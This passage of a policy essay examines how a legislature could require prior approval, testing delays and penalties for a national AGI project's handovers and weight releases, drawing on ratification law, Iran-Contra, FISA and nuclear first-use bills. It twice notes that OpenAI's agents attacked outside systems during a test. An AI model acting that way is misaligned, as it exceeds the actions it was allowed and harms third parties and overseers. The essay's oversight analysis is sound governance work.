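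Another option is to act once AI is doing enough of the research. Anthropic has a threshold like this, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that it already had. METR's investigation had taken 77 days, so a 60-day clock that started when the investigators arrived would have run out before they could say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

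The handover, meaning the first use of a significantly stronger model to improve its successors, is a better trigger. It is the last point at which deleting the model leaves behind only the knowledge of how to make it. It is also a definite event. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an outside auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, nobody may use that checkpoint for anything but safety testing. A different checkpoint has a different hash, so the developer cannot have a weak early version tested and then use a stronger one.

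The proposal lets the developer keep training during the wait. If training had to stop, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate and then take effect all at once when training resumed. But a model can do harm before any handover, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. The project would therefore need strict limits on what a model can access during training and testing, and the legislature would need to hear about the run when training begins, even if its consent is required only for the handover.

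"Significantly stronger" also needs a definition, or a project could take many small steps and never trigger the rule. Ten successive improvements of 10% make a model about 2.6 times as strong. The proposal therefore compares each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger the rule. It also sets a minimum level of ability, which exempts harmless models.

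In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific incident, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage and that the checkpoint could counter. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission within a set number of days. This small-scale version of notify-then-ratify suits the case because the use is narrow and officials can end it. It would stop working if officials could name a rival's lead as the incident, because that emergency has no obvious end and the natural response is to use the new model to develop the next one.

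## What a legislature can ratify afterwards

The emergency release in annawang's proposal depends on approval after the fact. American law lets Congress give such approval, which can take effect from the date of the original action, but refusing it may achieve much less.

### Lincoln in 1861

President Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of Southern ports on 19 April 1861, six days after Fort Sumter surrendered. Congress was out of session, as Vladeck notes in *The Prize Cases and the "Dual Theory" of the Civil War*, and did not return until 4 July, the date Lincoln had set. In those 76 days he also enlarged the army and navy and let commanders hold people without bringing them before a judge. In July he told Congress that he had enlarged the forces, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify the decision.

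On 6 August 1861, 109 days after the blockade proclamation, Congress declared Lincoln's military orders as valid as if it had authorised them in advance. It did not include the detentions. In 1863 it authorised those too, and made the president's order a defence against lawsuits over the arrests.

By August 1861 the navy had seized several merchant ships. The *Hiawatha*, a British vessel loaded with tobacco and cotton, had 15 days to leave Virginia but missed the deadline for lack of a strong enough steam tug. The navy captured it on 20 May, 45 days before Congress met. The owners of this and other ships argued that Lincoln had no power to impose a blockade.

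In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five to four that President Lincoln could blockade Southern ports in 1861 without waiting for Congress, because a president must meet an attack. The majority added that if he had needed Congress's consent, the law it passed that August approving his actions would "perfectly cure the defect". This was a fallback argument, so the case is weaker authority for ratification than that phrase suggests. The dissenters thought that Congress had first recognised a civil war on 13 July, and they would have held earlier captures of ships void, whatever Congress approved later.

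Lincoln's conduct is probably the best historical argument for letting an executive act first. The emergency was real, he acted in public, and he asked the legislature to judge what he had done. The legal question was also worth deciding, because a court that ruled against the government could have returned the seized ships or awarded their value.

### The rule and its limits

The same rule applies in peacetime. In *Swayne & Hoyt, Ltd. v. United States* (1937), an order from the Secretary of Commerce had cancelled a group of shipping companies' rates. The president had transferred this power to the secretary by executive order, perhaps without authority to do so. The Supreme Court saw no need to settle that question, because Congress had since recognised the transfer in legislation. The court held that Congress may ratify "acts which it might have authorized", and so give the force of law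 to an order that lacked it when the secretary issued it.

Courts still use the rule. A federal appeals court quoted an older version of it, from *Heinszen*, in a 2024 case brought by the Chinese camera maker Hikvision against the US communications regulator.

Congress cannot ratify an act that the Constitution forbids it to authorise. According to a Supreme Court decision, Congress must also still have the power to authorise the act when it ratifies it. Congress must also make its approval clear. In 2021 the government argued that Congress had ratified a public health agency's nationwide eviction ban by extending it for a month. A federal appeals court disagreed, because Congress had extended the ban without endorsing the agency's claim to have the power to impose it.

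Ratification can change who owes money to whom. In *United States v. Heinszen & Company* (1907), importers wanted refunds of duties that American officials had collected in the Philippines without authority. After they sued, Congress legalised the duties in 1906, and the importers lost. Congress can also protect officials from liability, as it did over the wartime arrests, and provide money for something that officials began without it. But the majority in the *Prize Cases* accepted that a retroactive law might not be valid against a defendant in a criminal trial.

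Ratification does not alter the event itself. If officials in a national AGI project published a model's weights without authority, Congress could later make the release lawful, shield the officials from lawsuits and pay their bills. If Congress refused, the release would remain unlawful and would still be permanent.

### Surveillance before a court order

Review after the fact can have some effect when the reviewer can still control how officials use what they gained. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires federal officials to get an order from a special court before they wiretap suspected foreign agents in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can let the surveillance start first if the facts would justify an order. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time, and the government must apply for the order within seven days. Congress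 originally allowed 24 hours and extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop. The government cannot use the recordings as evidence. It also cannot use or disclose what it learned about Americans without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

This remedy is partial because officials cannot forget the private conversations they have heard, but the law can still prevent much of the harm that would come from using the information. Congress passed the statute long before the emergency, and its consequences apply automatically, so nobody has to assemble a majority to impose them.

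A similar rule could cover emergency use of a model inside an AGI project. If a reviewer refused approval, staff would have to stop using the model and lock away its output. That might work for a report or a proposed experiment, but it would do little about altered code or a research method that staff had memorised.

### The ban on approving covert actions afterwards

Congress was stricter about covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must make a written *finding* that the operation supports foreign policy aims and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the president's decision when it is made, and officials have up to 48 hours to turn that record into a finding. Otherwise, a finding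 may not authorise anything that "already has occurred".

The 48 hours are for paperwork, so the president still has to decide before anyone acts. A companion section bars any agency from spending money on a covert action until there is a finding.

The ban grew out of the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 the Reagan administration secretly approved Israeli shipments of American-made missiles to Iran, partly hoping to free American hostages in the Middle East. A 1974 law required a presidential finding before the CIA spent money on covert operations. In November 1985 the CIA helped arrange transport for 18 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles without such a finding. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, then told its chief lawyer to draft a finding that would cover the flight retroactively.

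A draft presidential finding on the Iran arms sales stated that all earlier actions by US officials in support of the effort "are hereby ratified", according to a White House memorandum of July 1987 in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* file. Reagan signed the finding on 5 December 1985 and his staff made no copies, according to the congressional investigators' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). John Poindexter, the national security adviser, tore up the original on 21 November 1986, after the arms sales had become public. In testimony published by Brown University, he said he had wanted to protect the president from political embarrassment.

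The memorandum argued that the draft finding merely completed the record, because Reagan had orally approved the whole arms programme by September. But it conceded that his memory of the timing was "foggy" and that he did not specifically recall authorising the November shipment. A document written afterwards could not settle whether he had approved the flight before it left, though a short note made at the time might have.

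Reagan had signed another finding on 17 January 1986, in which he told the CIA's director not to report it to Congress, according to the text printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987). The administration later argued that it could tell Congress after the operation ended and still meet a legal duty to give notice "in a timely fashion".

The congressional committees that investigated the affair rejected both practices. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988) quotes their conclusion that ratification, a familiar idea in commercial law, was "inconsistent with the rationale of Findings". A finding was meant to make the president decide before an operation began.

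Reagan banned retroactive findings by directive in 1987, but a later president could have revoked the directive. *Covert Action* (Cumming, 2006) traces the attempts to put stricter rules into law. The Senate passed a bill in 1988 that the House never voted on, and President George H. W. Bush blocked another in 1990. He signed the present law in 1991. It kept the ban on retroactive findings, but Congress failed to get a fixed deadline for late notice. The president must normally inform the intelligence committees before a covert action starts, but may sometimes tell them later, in a "timely fashion".

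| | Emergency surveillance | Covert action |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the approval | A court | The president |
| What may come before it | Up to seven days of surveillance | Planning only |
| What may come after the act | The application and the court's decision | The written finding, within 48 hours of the president's decision |
| Effect of a refusal | Surveillance stops and the law restricts use of the information | The action cannot lawfully begin |

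Neither statute gives Congress a vote on the individual case. The Senate committee said in 1988 that it wanted "an effective voice" and was not asking for a veto. The ban on approving past acts binds only the president, so under the rule in *Swayne & Hoyt*, Congress could still pass a law to legalise a covert action that went ahead without a finding. An AGI statute could likewise stop officials from approving their own past acts, but it could not stop a later Congress from forgiving them.

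### Voting on an accomplished fact

Suppose that a legislature would have refused permission for an act because it expected a net harm of *N*. After the act, refusing can save only the recoverable share, *r*, of that harm. Refusing also has a cost, *K*, which includes the expense of reversing course and the political price of abandoning a policy under way. Legislators who consider only these consequences will refuse if

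**rN > K**

The table shows how much harm they would tolerate if *K* were 5.

| Recoverable share | Largest net harm the legislature would let stand |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 0 | No limit |

Legislators also care about principle and precedent, so real votes will not follow the table exactly. But an executive that expects something like this pattern has a reason to act first, and the reason is stronger when the act is harder to undo. It may also prefer the more permanent version of an act. For example, officials who wanted a model in public hands might publish the weights all at once because a legislature could still stop a gradual release.

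Presidents have used this advantage. In 1846 President James Polk sent troops into land that both the United States and Mexico claimed, and two battles took place before Congress voted on the war. The majority in the *Prize Cases* later described that vote as a ratification. Polk's supporters had put the statement that Mexico started the war into a bill to provide men and money, so members could reject the statement only by voting against supplying soldiers who were already under attack. The House passed the bill by 174 votes to 14. In January 1848, with the war almost over, a narrow House majority that included Abraham Lincoln, then a congressman, voted that Polk had begun it unnecessarily and unconstitutionally.

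Theodore Roosevelt was more open about the tactic. When a senior senator said in 1907 that Congress would not pay to send the US fleet to the Pacific, Roosevelt answered that he already had enough money to get it there. He added that if Congress would not pay for the return journey, the ships could stay in the Pacific. He recalled in his autobiography that there was "no further difficulty about the money".

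An executive can also act first in good faith. Lincoln believed that waiting would endanger the country, and Reagan was worried about the hostages, but their sincerity would not have helped a legislature that disagreed with them.

Legislators may also know too little for a serious vote. The president can restrict news of a sensitive covert action to eight congressional leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019), critics complain that these leaders cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Supporters of the restriction answer that the leaders can still object to the president directly or try to withhold money. In a secret AGI project, most legislators might hear of a decision only after officials had done other work that depended on it.

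Legislators sometimes resist the pressure to go along with a policy already under way. In June 2026, both chambers voted to end the Iran war while it was still unresolved. But that war could still continue, and members have less to gain from taking the same political risk when an action can no longer be stopped.

### Can a later vote still deter?

Officials may hold back from an act even when nobody could reverse it, because they expect Congress to punish them. An administration document in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library makes this argument against new rules on covert action. It says that Congress always finds out eventually and can then use its investigations and its control of money to exact "a severe political price". The administration had an interest in this conclusion because it opposed the rules, but such deterrence is plausible.

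Whether the threat works depends on what officials expect to gain. If acting first is worth 20 to an official who sees a 10% chance of a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is only 10, so the official will go ahead. To deter that official, Congress would have to raise the penalty above 200 or the chance of facing it above 20%.

The arms sales hurt Reagan politically once they were disclosed. In a New York Times/CBS poll, his approval fell from 67% to 46% within a month, though it had largely recovered by the time he left office. But fear of blame had also pushed him towards the sales in the first place. At a White House meeting in December 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the deal would be illegal. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled Reagan answering that Americans would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages "over this legal question". Weinberger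 replied with a joke about prison visiting hours. Shultz took the exchange as banter, but it shows that the people in the room had thought of the penalty.

In an AGI emergency, voters might blame officials at once for losing to a rival, but harm from a rushed release could appear years later, when someone else is in office.

In October 1984, Congress cut off funds for military aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Reagan's staff kept the rebels going with help from other countries, according to an account published by the American Presidency Project, and later with profits from selling arms to Iran. The cut-off made the operation harder to run and eventually turned it into a scandal, but didn't stop it. A national AGI project would probably be harder to fund in secret, since it would need enormous data centres, but it might also have wealthy private partners who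 could keep paying after a cut-off.

The criminal prosecutions after Iran-Contra were a weak deterrent to later officials. According to the Independent Counsel's *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993), the former State Department official Elliott Abrams pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours for withholding information from Congress. He was sentenced to two years' probation and 100 hours of community service, and was later pardoned. Prosecutors charged Weinberger with obstruction, perjury and false statements. Bush pardoned him on 24 December 1992, less than two weeks before the trial, according to a chapter of the prosecutors' final report published by the Federation of American Scientists.

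Appeals courts overturned the convictions of Poindexter and his aide Oliver North because the testimony both men gave Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses. Congress's investigation had therefore made it harder to punish the people responsible. The charges against Abrams, Weinberger and Poindexter concerned deceiving or obstructing investigators, so someone reading the record could conclude that lying about an unauthorised shipment was riskier than sending one.

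The evidence is better for the pressure a legislature exerts through its control of the next step. The Senate committee reported in 1988 that since 1980 the executive had given Congress prior notice of every covert action except those in the Iran-Contra affair, and had changed some programmes after hearing the committee's views. Intelligence agencies return to Congress for money every year, so they have reason to avoid angering it. Still, the committee could count only the operations it knew about, and much of this record shows the value of telling Congress beforehand. Officials rarely record what they decided not to do, so it is hard to tell how many other acts the prospect of a later vote prevented.

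If an AGI project needed new chips, electricity and money each year, Congress could respond to an unauthorised release by refusing to fund the next model. That threat would matter less to officials who thought the current model was the decisive one, or who expected to leave office soon.

These weaknesses suggest setting the legal consequences before an emergency. Congress must do so for criminal penalties, because the Constitution forbids it to make an act a crime after the fact. It could make releasing model weights without permission an offence, regardless of what legislators later thought of the release. A president could still pardon the offender, so Congress could also require the project's funding to stop automatically after an unauthorised release until Congress voted to restore it. A pardon cannot authorise spending from the Treasury, so the executive would have to win that vote or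 find other funds.

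## Precedents for permission beforehand: nuclear first use and hazardous experiments

Penalties fixed in advance may deter an official, but they don't require anyone else to agree before the act. While Congress was drafting the War Powers Resolution, the Senate voted down this stronger requirement for nuclear weapons. Nine years earlier, President John F. Kennedy had imposed a similar requirement on the government's own hazardous experiments, although he made himself the person who gave permission.

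### Senator Fulbright's amendment

The Senate's war powers bill was stricter than the War Powers Resolution that Congress eventually passed. It let the president use force without approval for 30 days instead of 60, and only in listed emergencies, such as an attack on the United States or the imminent threat of one. For any other use of force, Congress had to pass a law beforehand. The Resolution keeps a similar list only as a statement of Congress's view, so its main practical limit is the 60-day limit on unapproved force.

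The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged in *War Powers* (1973), a report on the bill, that perhaps most emergency uses of force would be "short-lived, one-shot actions" that ended well within the 30-day deadline. The committee expected the deadline to influence the president before he acted, because he would know that he needed majorities in both chambers to continue.

J. William Fulbright, the committee's chairman, thought this was not enough. He feared that a president could treat the power to forestall an attack as permission to strike first on his own judgment, and wrote that the 30-day limit might then be "ineffective, or indeed irrelevant". He also worried that a president might turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. He regarded that step as the beginning of "a whole new war" and wanted Congress to decide on it separately.

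His amendment took up a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. It let the president use the armed forces in any emergency that left no time for Congress to consent, but he "may not use nuclear weapons without the prior, explicit authorization of the Congress" unless he was responding to a nuclear attack or an "irrevocable launch" of nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so the president could have responded to one before it landed.

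The Senate rejected the amendment 68 to 10 on 12 April 1972. Fulbright offered the same text in committee the following year and lost 10 to 4.

These votes are poor evidence of what senators thought about nuclear first use. The amendment would also have replaced the bill's list of emergencies with one general clause, and the bill's sponsors considered that list half of its "heart and core". Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, a memorandum for members of Congress, finds in the Congressional Record that much of the debate was not about the Constitution. Senator Thomas Eagleton thought a war powers bill was the wrong place for a rule on nuclear weapons. Jacob Javits, the bill's first sponsor, said this was not the time to decide never to use a nuclear weapon "under any circumstances", though the amendment would not have ruled out all use.

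### The first-use bills

*Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) explains that the president can still order a nuclear attack at any time without anyone else's agreement. Military leaders may try to adjust an order to comply with the laws of armed conflict, but the Congressional Research Service finds no other legal barrier to first use.

Fulbright's idea returned in the 1980s. In *Common Ground*, Stone (1984) argued that no single person should be able to start using nuclear weapons in a conventional war. Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, hoped people could agree on this even if they disagreed about whether first use was ever justified. Constitutional lawyers debated a statute along these lines at a conference in Virginia in November 1985, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986)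 records the discussion.

Members of Congress introduced the first Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons bills in September 2016 and have reintroduced them several times, with changes in wording that matter for anyone writing a similar rule.

| | Fulbright, 1972 | 2017 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent required | Explicit authorisation by Congress | A declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike | The same |
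| Who decides that the enemy went first | Not stated | The president | The Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who must confirm it to the president |
| Form of the ban | A limit on using the armed forces | The same | A ban on spending federal money on the strike |

The bills would require more than Fulbright proposed. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, and an ordinary authorisation to use force, like the one it passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, would not be enough.

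Under the 2017 text, a president could have avoided the requirement by determining that the enemy had launched first. The same weakness appeared in the Iran war, when the president decided for himself whether hostilities had ended. The 2025 text requires two other officials to confirm the president's determination, as the middle row shows. This safeguard is modest because the president can dismiss both officials, but he would have to do so openly and quickly.

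Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced the current Senate version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), on 22 January 2025. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the House version the next day. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to that year's defence bill, under the title *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025). The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview*. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

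All of these texts leave the president free to retaliate. A retaliatory strike is as irreversible as a first strike, so the recoverable share is zero for both. They differ in *D*, the harm from delay. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and could destroy the weapons needed to respond, or kill the legislators, before they voted. A president considering a first strike during a conventional war would usually have more time.

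There would not always be enough time for a vote, though, and asking for one carries its own risk. A president who sought permission to strike first would be warning the enemy, who might then strike before the vote. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly to keep adversaries unsure. These are serious objections to the bills, but they apply much less to an AI project. A debate about publishing a model's weights would give a rival some information about the model but no reason to attack immediately.

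### Whether Congress can require permission

Opponents of a first-use law argue that the president is commander in chief and that choosing weapons is part of command. The lawyer Robert Turner compared such a law to Congress ordering the president to move a unit from one hill to another during a battle. In 2001 the Justice Department went further and advised that the method and timing of a response to terrorism were "for the President alone" to decide, but scholars dispute that opinion.

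The argument is strongest when the country is defending itself. The 2017 bill would have stopped the president from answering a non-nuclear attack, however large, with nuclear weapons until Congress had declared war. The *Prize Cases* support a president's power to respond to an attack, but Mulligan points out that Congress had not yet acted when Lincoln ordered his blockade, so Lincoln was not defying a statute.

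That difference matters under the test Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. A president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives him that power exclusively. The Court has found such an exclusive power in foreign relations perhaps once, in a 2015 case about recognising a foreign state's territory.

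Supporters of a first-use law rely on Congress's powers to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both. They reason that if Congress can refuse to build a weapon, it can also build one on condition that the president asks Congress's permission before using it first. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that the seizure of a ship was unlawful because it went beyond what a statute allowed, even though the president might have had the power to order it if Congress had passed no law. Mulligan found no case in which a court struck down a statute for intruding on the president's conduct of military operations. However, the statutes in the early naval cases limited which ships the navy could seize, not which weapons it could use.

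Javits was undecided on the constitutional question. He said Congress can keep a weapon out of the arsenal but, once the weapon is there, may be unable to tell the president "whether, when, or how" to use it. Senator John Sherman Cooper was more certain, and thought no statute could stop a president from using nuclear weapons to save the country.

Mulligan concludes that the law is unsettled and that courts might never settle it, because they usually avoid disputes between the branches over war. Supporters of requiring permission beforehand seem to have the better argument about an unprovoked strike, but the president's case gets stronger the more defensive the strike is.

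A statute for a national AGI project would have a stronger constitutional basis, because publishing weights or starting a training run is not a battlefield decision, and Congress would be setting terms for a programme it had created and paid for. By Javits's reasoning, the best time to set those terms is before the model exists. For example, Congress could fund a training run on condition that nobody publishes the resulting weights without its consent. The president's constitutional argument would be strongest if officials wanted to use an existing model to stop an attack in progress, which is also when waiting for Congress's consent would do the most harm.

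### Kennedy's rule for experiments

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, creating a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites. On 17 April 1963, President Kennedy sent a confidential order to the heads of nine departments and agencies and two of his advisers. The order, National Security Action Memorandum 235, *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects*, set out a procedure for any large experiment that might have "significant or protracted effects" on the physical or biological environment.

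| Question | Kennedy's rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | The head of the agency that wants to do the experiment |
| To whom? | The president's science adviser, and also the national security adviser if the experiment has major security implications |
| How early? | Soon enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment |
| What must the report contain? | A detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible direct and indirect effects |
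| Who reviews it? | The science adviser, or, for security experiments, whoever the national security adviser chooses |
| Who decides? | The president, before any experiment that may have significant or protracted adverse effects |

The order also required review of experiments likely to provoke allegations of such harm, at home or abroad, even if the agency was sure the allegations would be false. If the science adviser thought the evidence was inadequate, he could ask the agency for more studies or carry out an independent one, so he did not have to depend on estimates from the people who wanted to run the experiment.

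Secret experiments also needed permission beforehand. Kennedy's own example of an experiment with security implications was a nuclear test in the atmosphere. The government could consult the National Academy of Sciences about effects beyond the United States, and it was to inform the public early and widely once an experiment was approved, as far as national security allowed. This helps answer the claim that people outside a project can't review classified science before it happens.

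The order had gaps. It set no minimum number of days for the review and no penalty for failing to report. Agency heads made the initial decision about whether an experiment might qualify, and the national security adviser could choose a lighter procedure for security experiments. No statute required the arrangement, so a president could revoke or waive it.

President Jimmy Carter replaced the order in December 1977 with a directive, PD/NSC-25. It kept the prior review of large experiments, made the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responsible for it, and extended it to launches of nuclear systems into space. A panel drawn from several agencies made its own safety evaluation of those launches. NASA's Cassini probe, which carried plutonium to Saturn, went through this process before its launch in 1997. A 2019 presidential memorandum now governs such launches.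 It lets agency heads approve lower-risk government launches and reserves the riskiest for the president.

Congress has no vote under any of these orders. It tried to intervene in one experiment, a very large underground nuclear test called Cannikin on Amchitka Island in Alaska. The League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Scorecard 1971 1972 Senate* (1972) lists a Senate vote on an amendment by Alaska's Mike Gravel that would have delayed the test until 31 May 1972. The delay did not become law. Congress instead used its control of funding to require the president's direct approval before the test. President Nixon gave his approval, and the test took place on 6 November 1971.

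Presidential approval would be a weak check on a national AGI project, because the president would own the programme, want its results and probably be the person declaring the emergency. It does make someone senior look at the evidence and take responsibility, and it could stop a reckless agency, but not a reckless president.

### What carries over to AI

Publishing a model's weights resembles the nuclear case in that it is a single act that everyone involved can recognise and nobody can take back. A statute could forbid publishing without permission in one sentence, much as Fulbright's did for first use. The cases differ in what legislators would know when they voted. Physicists can predict the blast from a given warhead quite well, though not how the enemy will respond. The harm from a release depends on what millions of strangers will do with the model, so legislators would also need something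 like the evaluation that Kennedy demanded from his agencies.

Training runs resemble hazardous experiments more than nuclear first use, because nobody knows the result beforehand. Kennedy's broad test would suit them well. Under a similar rule, a project could not skip the review by saying it was confident that its next model would be safe. But a nuclear test can be reviewed before detonation, whereas a training run has no comparable moment, so the law would have to name a later step for approval, such as the handover of research to the new model.

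The exception for retaliation is much harder to transfer to AI. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, although warning systems have produced false alarms. No instrument can show that a rival has started using a dangerous model, and the rival's step may be small or ambiguous.

Senators argued about small provocations the day after Fulbright's defeat. According to the Congressional Record (1972), Senator Peter Dominick wanted the bill to let the president retaliate for attacks on American forces abroad. Otherwise, he said, the navy could shoot down aircraft attacking its ships in the Mediterranean but could not bomb their airfields. Javits thought the bill already allowed such a strike and did not want to give the president "a general hunting license". He cited the Vietcong attack on an American outpost at Pleiku in February 1965. He said the Johnson administration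 had been looking for an occasion to bomb North Vietnam and used the attack as a pretext to begin continuous air strikes.

An AI law that let officials act without permission whenever a rival "escalated" would invite the same abuse, because a rival releases a new model every few months. A safer exception, like the emergency release in annawang's proposal, would be limited to one observable incident and to a use that officials can stop.

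A clear rule also helps the people who receive the order. At present, an officer told to launch a nuclear first strike has to judge whether it would violate the laws of war, possibly within minutes. Under the first-use bills, the officer could also ask whether Congress had authorised the strike. A president might ignore the law, as Bridgeman argues happened at the start of the Iran war, but he can't launch a missile or upload a model's weights without help. An engineer in an AGI project may be unable to judge whether a release is wise, but could refuse to upload the file until shown the authorisation.

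## Getting prior approval fast enough

Having engineers ask to see an authorisation is a useful safeguard only if officials can get one in time. If permission takes six months, officials facing a real emergency will look for a way to act without it. Congress can move quickly. It declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 three days later. But the 2001 authorisation was so broad that later presidents relied on it to fight groups that had not existed when Congress voted.

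Congress very probably cannot speed up approval by letting a few members decide for it, such as the eight leaders who are told about sensitive covert actions. Under *Chadha*, a committee or a group of leaders cannot make law without both chambers and the president. But Congress can ban an act by statute now and lift the ban by another statute later. The ban stays unless both chambers vote to lift it, so either one can block the act by doing nothing, which is close to the one-chamber veto that *Chadha* struck down in 1983.

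Four procedures could produce consent faster than ordinary legislation. The times in the table are rough estimates, and a statute could shorten or lengthen most of them.

| Procedure | What officials supply | Who decides | Time during the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance conditional authorisation | Proof that the conditions Congress set now hold | Congress beforehand, then someone who checks the facts | Hours |
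| Hold that ends in refusal | The proposed act, test results and reasons | Both chambers and the president | Days to weeks |
| Board with statutory powers | A documented argument that the act is safe | Technical experts | Days, if they already know the model |
| Court order | Evidence that meets a test in the statute | A judge | Hours to days |

### Deciding before the emergency

Under *advance conditional authorisation*, the legislature consents before an emergency, and the consent takes effect only if stated conditions hold. Congress might, for instance, let the project give power companies hosted access to one named model for 14 days if a cyberattack cuts off electricity to a million homes. Officials would certify the facts, someone outside the project would confirm them, and access could start within hours.

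The slow part of prior approval is the bargaining before Congress votes. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes how the process might work. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a technical description, the test results, the planned safeguards, and rules on who could use the system and for what. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting that deployment, and the ban would still cover every other system.

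O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If a few AI systems do the work of whole departments, choosing a system will matter at least as much as choosing a department head. Congress also cannot write rules in advance for every choice an AI developer makes, but it can more easily assess claims about a particular system. When approving a system, Congress could allow security fixes without another vote, forbid riskier uses and let the deployment grow in stages. Employees who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

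O'Keefe would approve testing and development in advance, because the executive can't propose a system that it hasn't been allowed to build. An AGI project would need narrower advance approval, since a self-improving run is entirely development, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test. A statute for the project should give blanket approval only to testing in closed conditions, and require specific consent before a new model takes over research.

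Congress can let officials decide whether a condition holds, but it must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1928 case about tariffs. The Court has become stricter about vague grants of power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency would need clear authority from Congress to regulate AI models. A law that let officials "take all necessary measures against AI threats" would invite a court challenge and would be a poor safeguard even if the court upheld it.

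Advance consent can also go out of date. A law that named one model might be useless within months, but extending it to all successors would approve models nobody had tested. Congress could cover only successors that outside testers confirm are no more dangerous than the model it examined, and make the authorisation expire after six months. Some emergencies will still fall outside any list of conditions.

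### A hold that ends in refusal

Congress would have to vote during any emergency that nobody foresaw. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on military AI, introduced in June 2026, shows how to speed up such a vote. It would ban most weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists four exceptions, including missile interception and supervised systems that defend a particular place. The Defense Secretary would need Congress to approve any other such weapon system individually. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the request would include a classified annex covering the military need, the legal basis, the risks and the role of human judgment.

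The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A member introduces a joint resolution of approval within 30 days of the request.
2. The armed services committee in each chamber has 20 days to consider it, after which the resolution leaves the committee automatically.
3. The Senate can take it up by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate.
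4. Senators debate it for at most 10 hours, cannot amend it, and then vote.

An approval would last three years. If everyone used all the time allowed, the Senate could vote about 51 days after the request. A resolution introduced on the first day could reach a vote in about three weeks, or sooner if the committee cooperated.

That is quick for buying a weapon but slow for an emergency. The bill also sets no date by which the Senate must take up the resolution, and its fast floor procedure does not cover the House. A statute for an AGI project could treat the request as introduced on the day it arrived, give the committees three days and call for a vote in both chambers by day 10. If Congress had not approved the action by then, the request would lapse and the action would remain illegal. Each chamber can change its own rules, so no statute can guarantee a vote, but officials could not treat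 the lack of a vote as permission to act.

For other high-risk uses, including support for lethal targeting, Gillibrand's bill has a weaker procedure. A senior Pentagon official would have to approve the use, and the department would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment. To stop the deployment, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over a veto. In "extraordinary circumstances" the secretary could deploy first and report within 48 hours. The War Powers Resolution also requires a report within 48 hours, but it sets a deadline for withdrawing forces if Congress doesn't authorize their use, and the bill has no equivalent deadline.

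A rival bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the Defense Secretary waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict argues that a required vote is better than a waiver when AI could kill civilians with little human involvement. He is right about irreversible acts, because a waiver lets the official who wants to act decide that the rule does not apply. But no other senator had joined Gillibrand's bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill.

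### A board with the power to refuse

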